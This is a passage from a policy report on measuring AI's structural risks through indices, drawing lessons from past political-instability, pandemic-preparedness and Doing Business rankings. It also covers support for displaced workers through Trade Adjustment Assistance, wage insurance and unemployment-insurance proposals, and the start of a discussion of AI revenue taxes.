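| Integration | Commercial, defence | Adoption by businesses and armed forces |
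| Policy | Increase, decrease | Helpful policies proposed and carried out; refusals to adopt good practice or keep to agreements |
| Dependence | Individual, organisational | People's reliance on AI in making decisions; businesses' remaining need for human labour |

Much of the data already exists, for example in Stanford's AI Index and in statistics from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Other variables need more judgement. To measure defence integration, analysts would count press reports of military AI and study defence budgets, and experts would then score the results. Kilian suggests that language models could help, as long as someone checks their output for errors. Analysts would put every variable on the same scale, such as 1 to 100, and calculate a total for a country, an organisation or the world.

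The total would track forces that Kilian expects to cause harm, much as political risk indices help investors judge a country's stability. It would not give the probability of any particular harm. Some variables overlap. Kilian admits that organisational dependence is "quite similar to integration", so the index could count the same fact twice for a country whose firms adopt AI quickly.

Whoever builds the index will have to choose weights, and different reasonable weights can change which country looks worse. In the made-up example below, higher scores mean more risk, so a country with good policies gets a low policy score.

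| | Diffusion | Integration | Policy | Dependence | Total with equal weights | Total with 40% on diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 80 | 70 | 20 | 50 | 55 | 60 |
| Country B | 50 | 40 | 80 | 60 | 57.5 | 56 |

With equal weights, country B is at greater risk. But Kilian calls the speed of AI progress the dominant factor in the tension between AI and society, which is a good reason to give diffusion 40% of the weight and the other dimensions 20% each. Country A then scores 60 (32 + 14 + 4 + 10) and B scores 56 (20 + 8 + 16 + 12), so the change in weights alone reverses the ranking.

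Rescaling can have the same effect. Suppose diffusion is the share of firms using AI, and the country with the lowest share scores 0 and the highest scores 100. If shares range from 10% to 60%, A's 50% becomes a score of 80 and B's 35% becomes 50. If the share in a third country then rises to 90%, A's diffusion score drops to 50 and B's to about 31. With 40% of the weight on diffusion, A's total is now 48 and B's is 48.5, so B leads again because of a change in another country. Fixed end points, such as 0% and 100% of firms, would prevent this, but the problem of choosing weights would remain.

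### Measuring human influence

Kulveit and colleagues want to measure how much influence people still have over the economy, culture and the state. They list separate measures without combining them into one index. This avoids having to decide how much weight to give each measure, but makes it harder to tell whether that influence is shrinking overall.

Proposed economic indices would track AI's share of GDP separately from the shares of labour and capital. They would also track the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI and how much money AI systems spend without supervision. Proposed cultural indices include the share of popular content that people create and how many people have close relationships with AI systems. Political ones include the complexity of legislation, the role of AI in courts, policymaking and security forces, and how much democratic processes still influence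 outcomes.

Such indices could reveal a change that ordinary statistics miss. Kulveit and colleagues describe a future in which GDP grows quickly and people live comfortably, while AI systems make more and more of the economic decisions. A finance ministry that tracked only growth and incomes would see no sign of a problem.

But many of the measures are hard to define. If a bank manager approves 200 loans a day on an AI system's recommendation and rejects none, it is unclear whether the manager or the system is making the decisions. Kulveit and colleagues list among their open questions how to tell AI that helps people from AI that displaces their influence. AI's share of GDP is similarly hard to define. When AI drafts a contract and a lawyer corrects it, the law firm's fee is partly attributable to each.

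The complexity of legislation is easier to measure, but its link to AI is weak. Kulveit and colleagues chose it because citizens cannot easily influence laws they cannot understand. But laws were often long and obscure before AI, and a parliament could pass short, clear laws that leave all the important details to an automated system.

The most original proposal is to monitor where one kind of power turns into another, such as AI's role in lobbying and financial regulation. This would test the claim that economic, cultural and political changes reinforce one another, but it would require information that lobbyists and banks have little reason to share.

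### Forecasting political instability

The Political Instability Task Force, a research group funded by the US Central Intelligence Agency, has probably come closest to building a working index of this kind. Governments had long relied on experts to judge which countries were at risk. The experts' failure to predict major events encouraged researchers to try statistical models, according to USIP, a peace institute founded by the US Congress.

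Goldstone, Bates and colleagues (2010), in *A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability*, describe the task force's model. They identified 141 episodes of instability between 1955 and 2003, including civil wars, collapses of democracy and mass killings by governments. For 117 of them, they had reliable data from two years before the trouble started. They matched each of these with three randomly chosen countries in the same region that had stayed stable, and looked for differences between the two groups. Four variables were enough:

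- the type of government, in five categories
- infant mortality, relative to the world average
- whether at least four neighbouring countries had major armed conflicts
- whether the state discriminated heavily against a minority.

The type of government mattered most in forecasting instability. The odds of instability were more than 30 times higher in partial democracies with bitterly opposed factions than in full autocracies. Goldstone and colleagues also tried many other variables, including inequality, ethnic diversity and oil exports, but none improved the forecasts. More complicated methods did not help much either. This suggests that a long list of variables may not make an AI index more accurate.

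Goldstone and colleagues tested the model by imagining an analyst who forecast instability each year from 1995 to 2004, using coefficients estimated only from earlier data. The analyst would flag the 20% of countries with the highest risk. The table counts each country once per year.

| | Instability began two years later | Country stayed stable |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 18 | 233 |
| Not flagged | 3 | 992 |

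The model caught 18 of the 21 outbreaks and classified about 81% of all cases correctly. Outbreaks are so rare that an analyst who always predicted stability would have been right 98% of the time while missing every outbreak. Overall accuracy is less useful than the share of warnings that came true two years later, which was about 7%, or one in 14. Among countries without a warning, 0.3% had an outbreak.

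Some of the 233 false alarms were probably early warnings. Goldstone and colleagues estimated that almost half of the countries entering the top tenth of risk would become unstable within five years. Diplomats can still use a warning that is wrong 13 times out of 14 to decide which countries to watch, but it would be a poor reason to cut off aid or evacuate an embassy.

The test was also easier than a real forecast. The researchers had chosen their four variables using data up to 2003, so they already knew about most of the outbreaks in the test. Bowlsby, Chenoweth and colleagues (2019) later found in *The Future is a Moving Target* that the model's accuracy peaked in 1995 to 2004, the same period as the test, and was relatively poor afterwards. The Arab uprisings, which broke out in autocracies the model had rated fairly safe, explained only part of the decline. Bowlsby and colleagues found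 similar problems in models of armed conflict and nonviolent uprisings, and concluded that the causes of instability change over time.

Structural harm from AI would be harder to forecast, because nobody has recorded a completed case of gradual disempowerment, whereas the task force could learn from more than a hundred outbreaks. Without such cases, researchers can only ask experts which variables matter and how much weight each deserves. If the causes of civil war shifted within a decade or two, the causes of AI-related harm may shift faster, because AI is changing so quickly.

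### Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19

The Global Health Security Index rated 195 countries' ability to prevent, detect and respond to epidemics. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and the Economist Intelligence Unit published it in October 2019, months before COVID-19 spread around the world. The United States came first with 83.5 points out of 100 and Britain second with 77.9, according to the World Economic Forum's *These are the countries best prepared for health emergencies* (2020), but both then suffered heavy losses in the pandemic.

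*The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score* compared the ratings with deaths per million people up to July 2020. The correlation was 0.31, so countries with higher scores tended to report slightly more deaths.

*Risky Business*, a reply from the index's makers that NTI published early in the pandemic, says that no country was fully prepared and that capacity helps little if leaders don't use it. It also points out weaknesses hidden by the United States' top ranking. The country ranked 175th for access to healthcare and scored zero for public confidence in government. Its score fell from 83.5 to 76.8 when only the indicators most relevant to COVID-19 were counted.

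When an index averages its scores, excellent laboratories can offset a complete lack of public confidence. In an emergency they may not, because people who distrust the government may ignore its advice. This is a serious problem for an AI index, since trust is one of the three drivers of structural risk. Such an index could avoid it by requiring a minimum score in each dimension.

The early comparisons were biased against the index for two reasons. Countries with good health systems count more of their COVID-19 deaths, and they also tend to have older populations, who were much more likely to die. *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* adjusted for both. Before the adjustments, a 10% higher score was associated with a reported death rate about 3% higher at 300 days after a country's first case. After the adjustments, it was associated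 with a death rate about 10% lower, although the statistical evidence for this was borderline.

Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19*, made a similar comparison for 183 countries using excess deaths, or deaths above the number normally expected. They divided each country's excess deaths by the COVID-19 deaths it would have had if each age group had died at the American rate. For example, a young country with 10,000 excess deaths might have had 5,000 COVID-19 deaths at American rates, giving a ratio of 2, while an older country with the same number of excess deaths might have had 20,000, giving a ratio of 0.5.

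This adjustment changed the correlation between scores and deaths from 0.11 to −0.39, so countries with higher scores tended to have fewer deaths for their age structure. The relationship remained after Ledesma and colleagues accounted for national income, but it did not appear when they used estimates of excess deaths from the World Health Organization or *The Economist*. Some of the researchers worked for NTI, as the GHS Index website acknowledges. Their affiliation makes the failure to repeat the result with other estimates more troubling, though it does not show that the study is wrong.

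Ledesma and colleagues also found that, among the index's separate parts, government effectiveness had one of the strongest links with lower death ratios, with a correlation of −0.60. The correlation was only −0.12 for practising response plans and −0.03 for emergency response operations. The index may therefore have worked mainly because it included general measures of how well a country is run.

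*Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic*, by Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026), supports this reading. Among 59 countries, those with higher scores tended to have fewer excess deaths in 2020 and 2021. When the researchers analysed advanced and emerging economies separately, the link weakened and was no longer statistically significant in most years. Real effects are harder to detect in smaller samples, so the index may still have some value within each group. But advanced economies scored 57.9 on average and emerging ones 47.4, and much of the index's apparent success came from this difference between the groups.

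The result also depends on the period and countries studied. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, studied major European Union countries and Britain. Early in the pandemic, countries with higher scores had more deaths (a correlation of 0.52). The correlation had disappeared by the end of 2020, and by July 2021 it was −0.55, meaning that countries with higher scores had fewer deaths. PHCC, a New Zealand public health centre, reports that the index predicted deaths well in countries with land borders but not on islands, which could keep the virus out more easily.

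Neither Ledesma's main analysis nor Jang's tested a true forecast, because both used the index's 2021 edition, which appeared well into the pandemic. Together, the studies suggest that the index separated strong health systems from weak ones better than it seemed to in 2020. But they give little reason to trust it to show whether the United States was better prepared than Britain or the Netherlands, which is the kind of comparison people use rankings to make.

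An AI index could repeat the mistake of treating more reporting as more activity. If analysts measure military AI by counting press reports, as Kilian suggests, a country with a free press and public defence budgets will appear to be arming faster than a secretive rival. Governments might then react to a difference in openness as if it were a difference in weapons.

### How the Doing Business ranking lost its credibility

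The World Bank's Doing Business reports ranked countries by how easy their rules made it to run a company. Governments could improve their position every year, whereas a health ranking is tested only when disease strikes. India made a higher ranking a national goal and rose from 142nd to 63rd place in five years. It is hard to know how much of India's reform would have happened without the ranking. The scores also covered only Mumbai and Delhi, so the rise showed little about conditions for businesses elsewhere in India.

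The ranking's influence also gave governments a reason to try to sway the people who compiled it. Under pressure from national governments, senior World Bank staff pushed researchers to change their findings, and the researchers did so, according to the Conversable Economist's *The World Bank Kills Its Doing Business Report* (2021). The law firm WilmerHale investigated the 2018 and 2020 reports for the Bank's board, reviewing some 80,000 documents, according to Devex's *World Bank scraps Doing Business rankings due to data irregularities*.

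According to Devex's *The World Bank's Doing Business scandal*, investigators concluded that aides to the Bank's president, Jim Kim, first looked for changes to the method that would raise China's score in the 2018 report, such as including Hong Kong in China's data. They found that Kristalina Georgieva, then the Bank's chief executive, later took over the effort and approved changes that staff could defend as differences of expert opinion. Georgieva, who went on to lead the International Monetary Fund, rejected the findings about her role.

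The investigators also strongly criticised Simeon Djankov, one of the project's founders, over the data for the 2020 report, according to a London School of Economics blog. The World Bank (2021) ended the series on 16 September 2021, saying that trust in its research was "vital".

The China case shows why expert judgement is a weak point in a ranking that governments care about. Staff could help China by choosing the most favourable of several defensible answers, without inventing any numbers. Kilian's index would involve many such choices, including what weights to use, which press reports to select and which policies to count as beneficial. Countries that host large AI companies, and the companies themselves, would have strong reasons to dispute each of them.

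Governments could also improve their scores honestly without reducing any risk. If the index rewards the number of AI policies, a parliament can pass ten small laws instead of a single demanding one. Kilian would give credit for carrying policies out as well as for proposing them, which helps, but a government could still earn credit for carrying out a useless policy.

### What an AI index could do now

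The older indices best support a modest comparison of readiness, in which readers look at each measure separately and ignore small differences. Forecasting has worked for events with a long history, but only for a time. Ranking countries can get governments to act, but they may focus on improving their scores, and the scores may become less reliable as governments care more about them.

*An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) comes close to this modest version. It assesses the AI policies of China, India, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Britain, the United States and the European Union as they stood in mid-August 2026. Scorers compare each group of policies with written descriptions of different levels of performance and identify the legal or policy text behind every judgement. They also record missing evidence and keep the categories separate.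 A country cannot gain points for having a large economy or more computing power.

This method would make it harder to change scores quietly, because outsiders could check the text behind each one. A simple count of policies would reveal little. For example, the American AI Action Plan of July 2025 contains more than 90 actions, many of which aim to remove barriers to AI development. Someone using Kilian's index would have to decide how many of them made the country safer.

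Prabhakar and colleagues assess only what governments have promised on paper, not how well they enforce it or what it achieves. The pandemic ranking had the same weakness, since it relied on public information about plans and capacities. A high score for AI policy could therefore turn out to be a poor guide to how well a government manages AI risks.

Real data on human influence is harder to find. The chat logs behind California's job exposure scores record which tasks people bring to an AI system, but not whether a person still makes the final decision. A government could start by recording how often its own officials overrule AI recommendations on benefits, visas or tax audits, and publishing the figures each year. A falling rate could mean that the systems had improved or that officials had stopped checking them, so auditors would need to review a random sample of cases by hand.

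Anyone who wants an AI index to forecast harm should first name the events it is meant to predict, such as the collapse of a safety agreement or a sharp fall in trust in elections. They could then publish the scores, wait two years and count the hits and false alarms, as the task force did. People outside the governments and companies being scored should do the counting. The first results would be rough because there would be few events to learn from, but researchers could begin to drop unhelpful variables and base the weights on evidence.

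## Helping displaced workers: Trade Adjustment Assistance in the United States

From 1962 to 2022, the United States ran Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA), a programme for workers who lost their jobs because of foreign competition. It paid for retraining and longer unemployment benefits, and in later years it topped up the pay of older workers who took a worse-paid job. Retraining probably raised earnings for several years, and the top-ups may have saved the government money. But TAA reached few workers, and only after an official had found that trade caused their layoff. Officials would find it much harder to establish that AI caused a layoff.

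### Why trade is a fair comparison

Cheap imports save most households a little money, but when they force a factory to close, a few hundred families can lose most of their income. AI could distribute gains and losses similarly. If an insurer replaces its claims staff with AI, millions of customers may pay slightly less, but the staff bear nearly all the loss.

According to *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?* (Hyman 2018), the United States lost about 6 million manufacturing jobs between 2000 and 2016, even as manufacturers' revenues grew. Researchers found that many displaced workers were still underemployed and underpaid years later. This changed the long-held view among economists that growing industries would absorb displaced workers without much trouble.

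One reason is that long-serving employees' knowledge of their own firm's products, processes and people is worth less to another employer, as the Chicago Fed article *Is retraining displaced workers a good investment?* explains. Hyman, Kovak and Leive (2024), in *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers*, followed people who lost their jobs around age 50 at firms that had applied for TAA. Four years later, only about 60% had work, and the group as a whole earned slightly more than half of what it had before.

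### How the programme worked

A worker could not simply apply for TAA after losing a job. The process had several steps.

1. The workers, their union, their employer or a local job centre petitioned the Department of Labor.
2. An investigator checked whether imports had reduced the firm's sales, whether the firm had moved production abroad, or whether it was a supplier or customer of another firm in one of those positions. The investigator could demand confidential company records.
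3. If the department certified the petition, everyone who lost a job at that plant within a set period qualified. The period usually ran from a year before the petition to two years after the decision.
4. Workers could then enrol in training at the government's expense and receive weekly payments after their ordinary unemployment benefits ran out.

Under the rules Congress passed in 2002, a worker could typically receive 26 weeks of ordinary benefits, 26 weeks of extended payments and another 52 weeks while in training, for two years in all. Workers who needed remedial classes could get a further 26 weeks. The Department of Labor certified about 61% of petitions over the life of the programme. The department's authority to certify new petitions lapsed in 2022, when Congress did not renew it.

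### What retraining achieved

TAA was an entitlement, so researchers could not randomly deny it to eligible workers. *Estimated Impacts for Participants in the Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) Program* (Schochet, D'Amico and colleagues, 2012) instead matched participants with similar people from the same areas who had also lost manufacturing jobs but did not qualify. Both groups had claimed unemployment benefits after losing their jobs in 2005 and 2006, and the researchers followed them for four years in 26 states.

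| | TAA participants | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Received training | 66% | 27% |
| Average time in education and training | 49 weeks | 6 weeks |
| Gained a qualification | 51% | 21% |
| Weeks worked in the fourth year | 33 | 35 |

Despite the extra training, participants earned about $3,300 less than the comparison group in the fourth year. Of those who trained for a particular occupation, only 37% worked in it. The share was above half for health practitioners, production workers and transport workers, but about a third for those trained in office support. The Heritage Foundation's *Trade Adjustment Assistance* cited the evaluation as a reason for Congress to let the programme expire.

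Hyman reached a much more favourable result by using the way the department assigned petitions to investigators, which was more or less random. Some investigators were more lenient than others, so two similar groups of workers could get different decisions by luck.

For example, suppose lenient investigators approve 70% of cases and strict ones 50%, and workers assigned to lenient investigators later earn $6,000 more on average. Since the two groups are otherwise alike, the 20 extra approvals per 100 workers must explain the difference. Approval therefore raised earnings by an average of $6,000 divided by 0.2, or $30,000, for workers whose approval depended on which investigator they got.

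Using data on about 300,000 workers, Hyman found that TAA recipients gave up roughly $10,000 in earnings while they trained but had earned about $50,000 more in total after ten years. Higher wages accounted for a third of the gain, and more time employed accounted for most of the rest. In areas with high unemployment, TAA made workers about 28 percentage points more likely to change industry and 20 points more likely to move to another local labour market.

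The gain in yearly earnings had disappeared by the tenth year. It faded only in states where training was short, so Hyman suspects short courses taught skills that soon went out of date. Training and extended benefits cost about $25,000 a year for two years, roughly as much as workers gained. Hyman estimates a yearly return between 0% and 9.1%, and thinks the true figure may be higher because TAA probably kept some people off disability benefits.

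### Why the two studies disagree

People who soon found another job had little reason to enrol in TAA, so participants were probably more likely to be struggling to find work. Schochet and colleagues matched the groups on many characteristics but could not observe everything that affects a person's job prospects. When they compared participants only with people who had used up their ordinary benefits, TAA appeared to raise employment and leave earnings unchanged by the end of the study. They treat this as the most favourable plausible estimate, since TAA itself may have encouraged people to stay on benefits longer. Hyman's method largely avoids bias from differences between people who enrol and people who don't, because workers did not choose their investigator.

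Participants in the earlier study also had bad timing, since many finished training in the depths of the recession that began in late 2007, while most of the comparison group had gone back to work before it. The earnings gap was still narrowing when the study ended after four years. Hyman followed workers for ten years and included people who lost their jobs in better economic times.

Hyman's estimate is therefore the better measure of TAA's causal effect, but it applies to borderline cases, which a lenient investigator would approve and a strict one would reject. The effect may have been different at a plant that had obviously closed because of imports. The study by Schochet and colleagues covers typical participants, but only those who lost their jobs just before a deep recession.

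Research on other programmes also suggests that training takes time to work. Card and colleagues' 2010 review of 97 evaluations, which Hyman cites, found that training often looked ineffective at first but tended to help in the medium term. A later review by Card and others, cited by Hyman, Kovak and Leive, found weaker results for older workers. Schochet and colleagues found a similar age difference within TAA. Younger participants had roughly caught up with their comparison group by the middle of the third year, but older ones remained behind.

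### Wage insurance for older workers

In 2002, Congress added a pilot of wage insurance for workers aged 50 and over, who have fewer years left to benefit from new skills. The program became permanent, with looser rules, in 2009. It paid half the difference between a worker's old and new pay for up to two years and did not require training. The usual maximum was $10,000 in total, and the new job could pay no more than $50,000 a year. The two years began when the worker started the new job or used up ordinary unemployment benefits, whichever came first.

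In the examples below, ordinary benefits last six months.

| Old salary | New salary | Time out of work | Wage insurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | $40,000 | 3 months | $5,000 a year for two years, or $10,000 |
| $50,000 | $40,000 | 12 months | $5,000 a year for 18 months, or $7,500 |
| $50,000 | $30,000 | 3 months | $10,000, because of the maximum |
| $90,000 | $60,000 | 3 months | Nothing, because the new salary is too high |

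The scheme gives people a reason to find a new job quickly and to accept lower pay. It could also push them into poor jobs they would have been better off refusing. Hyman, Kovak and Leive tested this by comparing workers who were just over 50 when they lost their jobs with those who were just under. Their data covered 76,500 workers at about 1,000 firms.

Workers became eligible for wage insurance at 50, but disability benefits also become easier to get at that age, which may lead some people to stop working. The researchers therefore also looked at workers whose TAA petitions had failed and who could not get wage insurance at any age. Suppose employment is 7 percentage points higher just above the age limit than just below it among certified workers, but 3 points lower among rejected ones. The estimated effect of wage insurance is then 10 points, because without it employment among certified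 workers would presumably have been 3 points lower too.

Hyman, Kovak and Leive found that access to wage insurance raised employment by 8 to 17 percentage points during the first two years. The effect had disappeared after four years, but by then eligible workers had earned over $18,000 more in total, not counting the insurance payments, than workers just too young to qualify, who had earned about $68,600 on average. This large gain came mostly from returning to work sooner, and the researchers found no sign that people had settled for worse jobs. Eligible workers were no more likely to move into a different industry, although some supporters of the scheme had hoped they would be.

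Wage insurance appears to have saved the government roughly $7,700 per eligible worker. For each of these workers, the government gained about $10,800 from extra taxes and lower unemployment benefits. On the most likely assumptions, it spent about $3,000 on wage insurance payments and $150 on administration. By contrast, most training programmes for adults cost the government more than they bring back.

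This result is strong, but it applies to people close to 50 in a small scheme. Fewer than 0.3% of new unemployment claimants could get wage insurance, so employers had no reason to change the wages they offered. If every displaced worker were eligible, employers might offer lower wages, and some people would get jobs that others would otherwise have taken. The main analysis focused on firms whose workers were more likely to use the scheme, but including all the firms did not change the broad conclusions.

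Evidence from other countries is less encouraging. A Canadian trial had modest effects, partly because workers had to find a full-time job within 26 weeks, and few people used a similar German scheme. In the American study, the comparison group could still get TAA training and extended benefits, so the study does not show what wage insurance would do for people with no other help. An earlier study of Virginia, *Wage Insurance and Labor Market Trajectories* (Hyman, Kovak and colleagues, 2021), suggests that wage insurance and TAA training may have similar long-run effects.

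### Too small to change the politics of trade

TAA was small compared with the problem it addressed. Between 2009 and 2022 it spent $9.2 billion on about 341,000 workers, or about $27,000 each. Even in the unusually busy years after the financial crisis, it served only around 200,000 people a year, and by 2021 that had fallen to about 21,000. Imports caused far more of the 6 million manufacturing job losses between 2000 and 2016 than TAA dealt with, though not all of them. Hyman cites research showing that workers hurt by Chinese competition turned mainly to disability benefits instead.

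Many workers never applied because nobody had filed a petition for their plant. Of those who qualified for TAA, only about half received significant help, according to Schochet and colleagues. In one survey, just 53% of eligible workers knew about wage insurance.

This limited reach matters because TAA also had a political purpose. *Trade Adjustment Assistance Under the U.S. Trade Act of 1974* (Richardson, 1980) lists among its goals to "bleed political pressure for protectionism". None of the three evaluations measured whether it did. Other research has linked job losses from trade to political polarisation, so good support might have made people less angry. But a programme that most affected workers never used is unlikely to have shifted national opinion, even if it made some difference in towns where a certified plant had closed. A government that hopes to preserve public support for AI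 by compensating displaced workers would need to reach many more of them than TAA did.

### What would change with AI

The Century Foundation, a progressive think tank, has proposed extending TAA to jobs lost to technology. The Department of Labor would keep a list of affected occupations and combine it with information about each layoff. This would be simpler than proving that AI caused a particular layoff, which employers have little reason to admit. Even TAA's investigators, who could demand company records, had to use a lot of judgement to separate the effects of imports from those of automation.

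But the list would be hard to draw up. In *AI Exposure Scores*, Lund, Euyang and colleagues (2026) describe an experiment in which three recent AI models rated occupations by the method behind California's potential exposure scores. The average scores differed by a factor of as much as 3.6, and the ratings differed most for supervisors and for jobs that mix physical and mental work. They also review research that found no single exposure score predicts unemployment risk well. Combining several measures gives better predictions, but an official would still have to choose a cut-off, and a worker just below it could lose two years of support.

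The same uncertainty makes it hard to choose what to teach. A course in bookkeeping or office administration could prepare a displaced worker for another job that AI is about to change. TAA had trouble placing office trainees even before modern AI. Its better results in health care, production and transport may be more relevant now, because much of that work is physical, but advances in robotics could change that work too.

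If AI makes skills go out of date sooner, training will also have less time to pay for itself. As a rough illustration, suppose a worker gives up $10,000 during two years of training, then earns an extra $15,000 a year at first, with the gain shrinking steadily to zero over the next eight years. The extra earnings total $60,000, leaving the worker $50,000 ahead, as in Hyman's study. If the gain shrank to zero over four years instead, the worker would be only $20,000 ahead, but the government would still have spent about $50,000. That would be a poor investment in skills, though some of the money supports the family while the worker studies, which has value in itself.

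Wage insurance avoids the need to predict which skills will last, but its rules would have to change. Only 17% of the certified workers whom Hyman, Kovak and Leive studied had a degree, whereas many of the occupations most exposed to AI employ mostly graduates. A software developer whose pay fell from $130,000 to $80,000 would have got nothing from the old scheme because of the $50,000 limit. Raising the limit would help, but the government would then give money to people who still earned more than most taxpayers. The scheme also works only if employers are hiring, so it could do little if AI reduced the number of jobs of all kinds.

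Neither TAA's retraining nor wage insurance would reach young people who can't get a first job because of AI, since they have not had a layoff that could be certified for TAA or a previous salary that could be insured.

### Insurance that expands automatically

A government can improve support for everyone who loses a job, instead of tying help to the cause. The Economic Policy Institute's *A pro-worker AI policy playbook* recommends a stronger safety net for people who lose work "for any reason". Officials would not need to determine which workers lost their jobs to AI, and a translator laid off because of a budget cut would get the same help as one replaced by AI.

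Senator Ron Wyden, the senior Democrat on the Senate Finance Committee, proposed the *Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act* (US Senate, 2026) on 23 October 2026. It would require every state to offer at least 26 weeks of unemployment benefits by 2028. OnLabor reports that ten states offered less than that before the pandemic. The duration would also depend on the state of the economy. *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears* (Blake, 2026) reports that benefits could last 52 weeks when the unemployment rate reaches 8.5%.

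Such a trigger lets a government prepare for AI without predicting what it will do. The extra weeks of benefits cost almost nothing unless mass unemployment comes, and if it does, help can start without new legislation. In March 2020 Congress had to write emergency benefits after the pandemic had begun, and those programmes left the underlying system unchanged, according to the *Unemployment Insurance Modernization and Recession Readiness Act of 2025 Section-by-Section Summary* (2025) from Senator Bennet's office.

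But an unemployment rate of 8.5% is a high threshold for a problem that may affect only some occupations. The American labour force is about 170 million people, so if AI put 2 million of them out of work in a year, the unemployment rate would rise by only 1.2 percentage points. Starting from 4.5%, it would reach 5.7%, far below the 8.5% required for a full year of benefits, even though many of the 2 million might need longer than usual to find new work. Without the financial crisis, the loss of 6 million factory jobs over 16 years would probably not have pushed unemployment to the threshold either. A government could add a second trigger for when people in particular occupations stay out of work unusually long.

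The level of benefits matters as well as how long they last. The bill would replace at least 75% of a worker's earnings in their best recent quarter, up to a state maximum. That maximum could be no lower than two-thirds of the state's average weekly wage. In a state with an average wage of $1,200 a week, it would have to be at least $800. Someone who had earned $1,000 a week would get at least $750. A professional who had earned $2,000 might get only $800, or 40% of their old pay, and could struggle to pay their mortgage.

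Two other parts of the bill are for people whom longer benefits would not help enough. *Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security* (Senate Finance Committee, 2026) describes a jobseeker's allowance that would cover people outside ordinary unemployment insurance, including gig workers. The Senate Finance Committee (2023) described an earlier version that would have paid $250 a week and explicitly included people looking for their first job, so it would have helped some of the graduates whom TAA would have missed.

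The bill would also pay "Transition Wages" to workers displaced by AI while they retrain. Blake reports that these could last up to 26 extra weeks, but also cites a Roll Call report of income support for up to two years. Somebody would again have to decide which workers lost their jobs because of AI.

| Approach | What a worker has to show | Who could miss out |
|---|---|---|
| TAA | That officials blamed trade for the layoff | Workers at plants without a successful petition |
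| TAA extended to technology | That the layoff hit an occupation on an official list | Workers in occupations not yet on the list |
| Longer insurance in a downturn | That they lost a job and had earned enough to qualify | People who need more time in an otherwise strong economy |
| Wage insurance for any job loss | That their new job pays less than their old one | People who cannot find a job |

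Longer benefits alone would not be enough for workers whose skills are permanently less in demand. Monroe (2026) argues in *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era* that sweeping job losses would also call for other policies. Many of the competing proposals in Congress would create training programmes (CBS News, *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net*, 2026). Supporters of one proposal say it would make the AI industry pay for training and a stronger safety net (Senator Mark Kelly's office, *Make AI Work for Americans Act*, 2026). TAA's record suggests that courses need to be long enough to teach lasting skills, and that sponsors should not expect higher earnings within the first few years.

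Wyden's bill has little chance of passing soon. Democrats lacked a Senate majority when he introduced it, and it will expire with the current Congress in early January 2027, after which it would have to be reintroduced. Meanwhile, the Trump administration has proposed making people on unemployment benefits search for more jobs each week, according to CBS News' *Trump administration proposes stricter work search rules to qualify for unemployment benefits* (2026).

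A state could start smaller by offering wage insurance to anyone who loses a long-held job, whatever the reason. The state would need only the worker's old and new pay, which employers already report for unemployment insurance. If it had money for only some applicants, it could choose them by lottery and compare their later earnings with those of the applicants who weren't chosen. This comparison would provide better evidence than any of the TAA studies and show whether wage insurance also works for younger workers and people who lose office jobs.

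## Sharing the gains: the Alaska dividend and proposed taxes on AI

If AI moves income from workers to the owners of AI companies, a government could tax or own part of the gain and pay it out to everyone. Unlike Trade Adjustment Assistance, such a payment would reach graduates who have not yet found a job, and no official would have to decide whether AI caused a layoff. Alaska has shared its oil wealth in a similar way since 1982, with no clear loss of employment. Since 2016, however, its politicians have paid out less than the legal formula requires. A more serious worry is that a state that depends on AI revenue would have less reason to listen to its citizens. The record of oil-rich countries suggests that this can happen, mainly in those that were not democracies when the money arrived.

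### Why governments may need new revenue

Governments depend heavily on taxing what people earn and what they buy. In *Public finance in the age of AI*, the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood warn that AI able to do virtually all paid work could gradually erode both. (Korinek is an unpaid adviser to Anthropic.) Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, quote Korinek and Lockwood's formula for the largest share of national output that a government could collect by taxing work:

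(1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α))

Here α is the share of income that goes to capital, meaning the owners of companies, machines and software, and ε measures how strongly taxable work shrinks as taxes rise. If α is 0.4, roughly the American level, and ε is 0.5, the maximum revenue is about 46% of output. If α rises to 0.8, the maximum falls to about 18%. No government would want to collect 46% of output, but several European countries already raise more than 18% from labour.

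### How a token tax would work

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and AI companies often charge by the token. Irwin and colleagues propose adding a percentage tax to that price. With a 10% tax, a dollar's worth of tokens would bring the government 10 cents. The tax would go to the country where the customer is, so Argentina could tax Argentine use of an American model even if the model ran in a data centre somewhere with low taxes. AI companies with revenue below a threshold would pay nothing.

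The cloud company that supplies the computing power would calculate the tax and report it to the government, because it has its own records of what ran on its machines. An AI company might try to understate its token count, pass off an expensive model as a cheap one, or leave out the hidden tokens that some models use for reasoning before they answer. Irwin and colleagues propose three checks against this, each more intrusive than the last.

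1. The cloud company compares the reported number of tokens with its own logs.
2. If that does not settle the matter, the AI company pays a standard amount based on average use of that type of model. Norway limits tax avoidance by oil companies in a similar way, with official prices.
3. If that also fails, the AI company has to show auditors how its model produced the text.

Researchers cannot yet do the first two reliably, so Irwin and colleagues accept that auditors would currently need the third. Companies are likely to resist this because it exposes trade secrets.

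Some of these measures may be unnecessary. If the tax is a percentage of the bill, a tax office can check invoices, as it does for any sales tax. Token counts matter mainly when a company bundles AI with another product, such as a flat-rate subscription to office software.

A bigger weakness is that the tax would cover only final consumers. Irwin and colleagues exempt business purchases to avoid discouraging investment in AI, so an insurer that replaced its claims staff with AI would pay no token tax, while a pensioner chatting with an AI system at home would. One purpose of the tax is to remove the advantage that software has over workers because wages are taxed more heavily than capital. The exemption would leave that advantage intact in most workplaces. A general sales tax that included insurance policies would capture more of the gain, and Korinek and Lockwood favour taxing consumption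 while people are still the main consumers.

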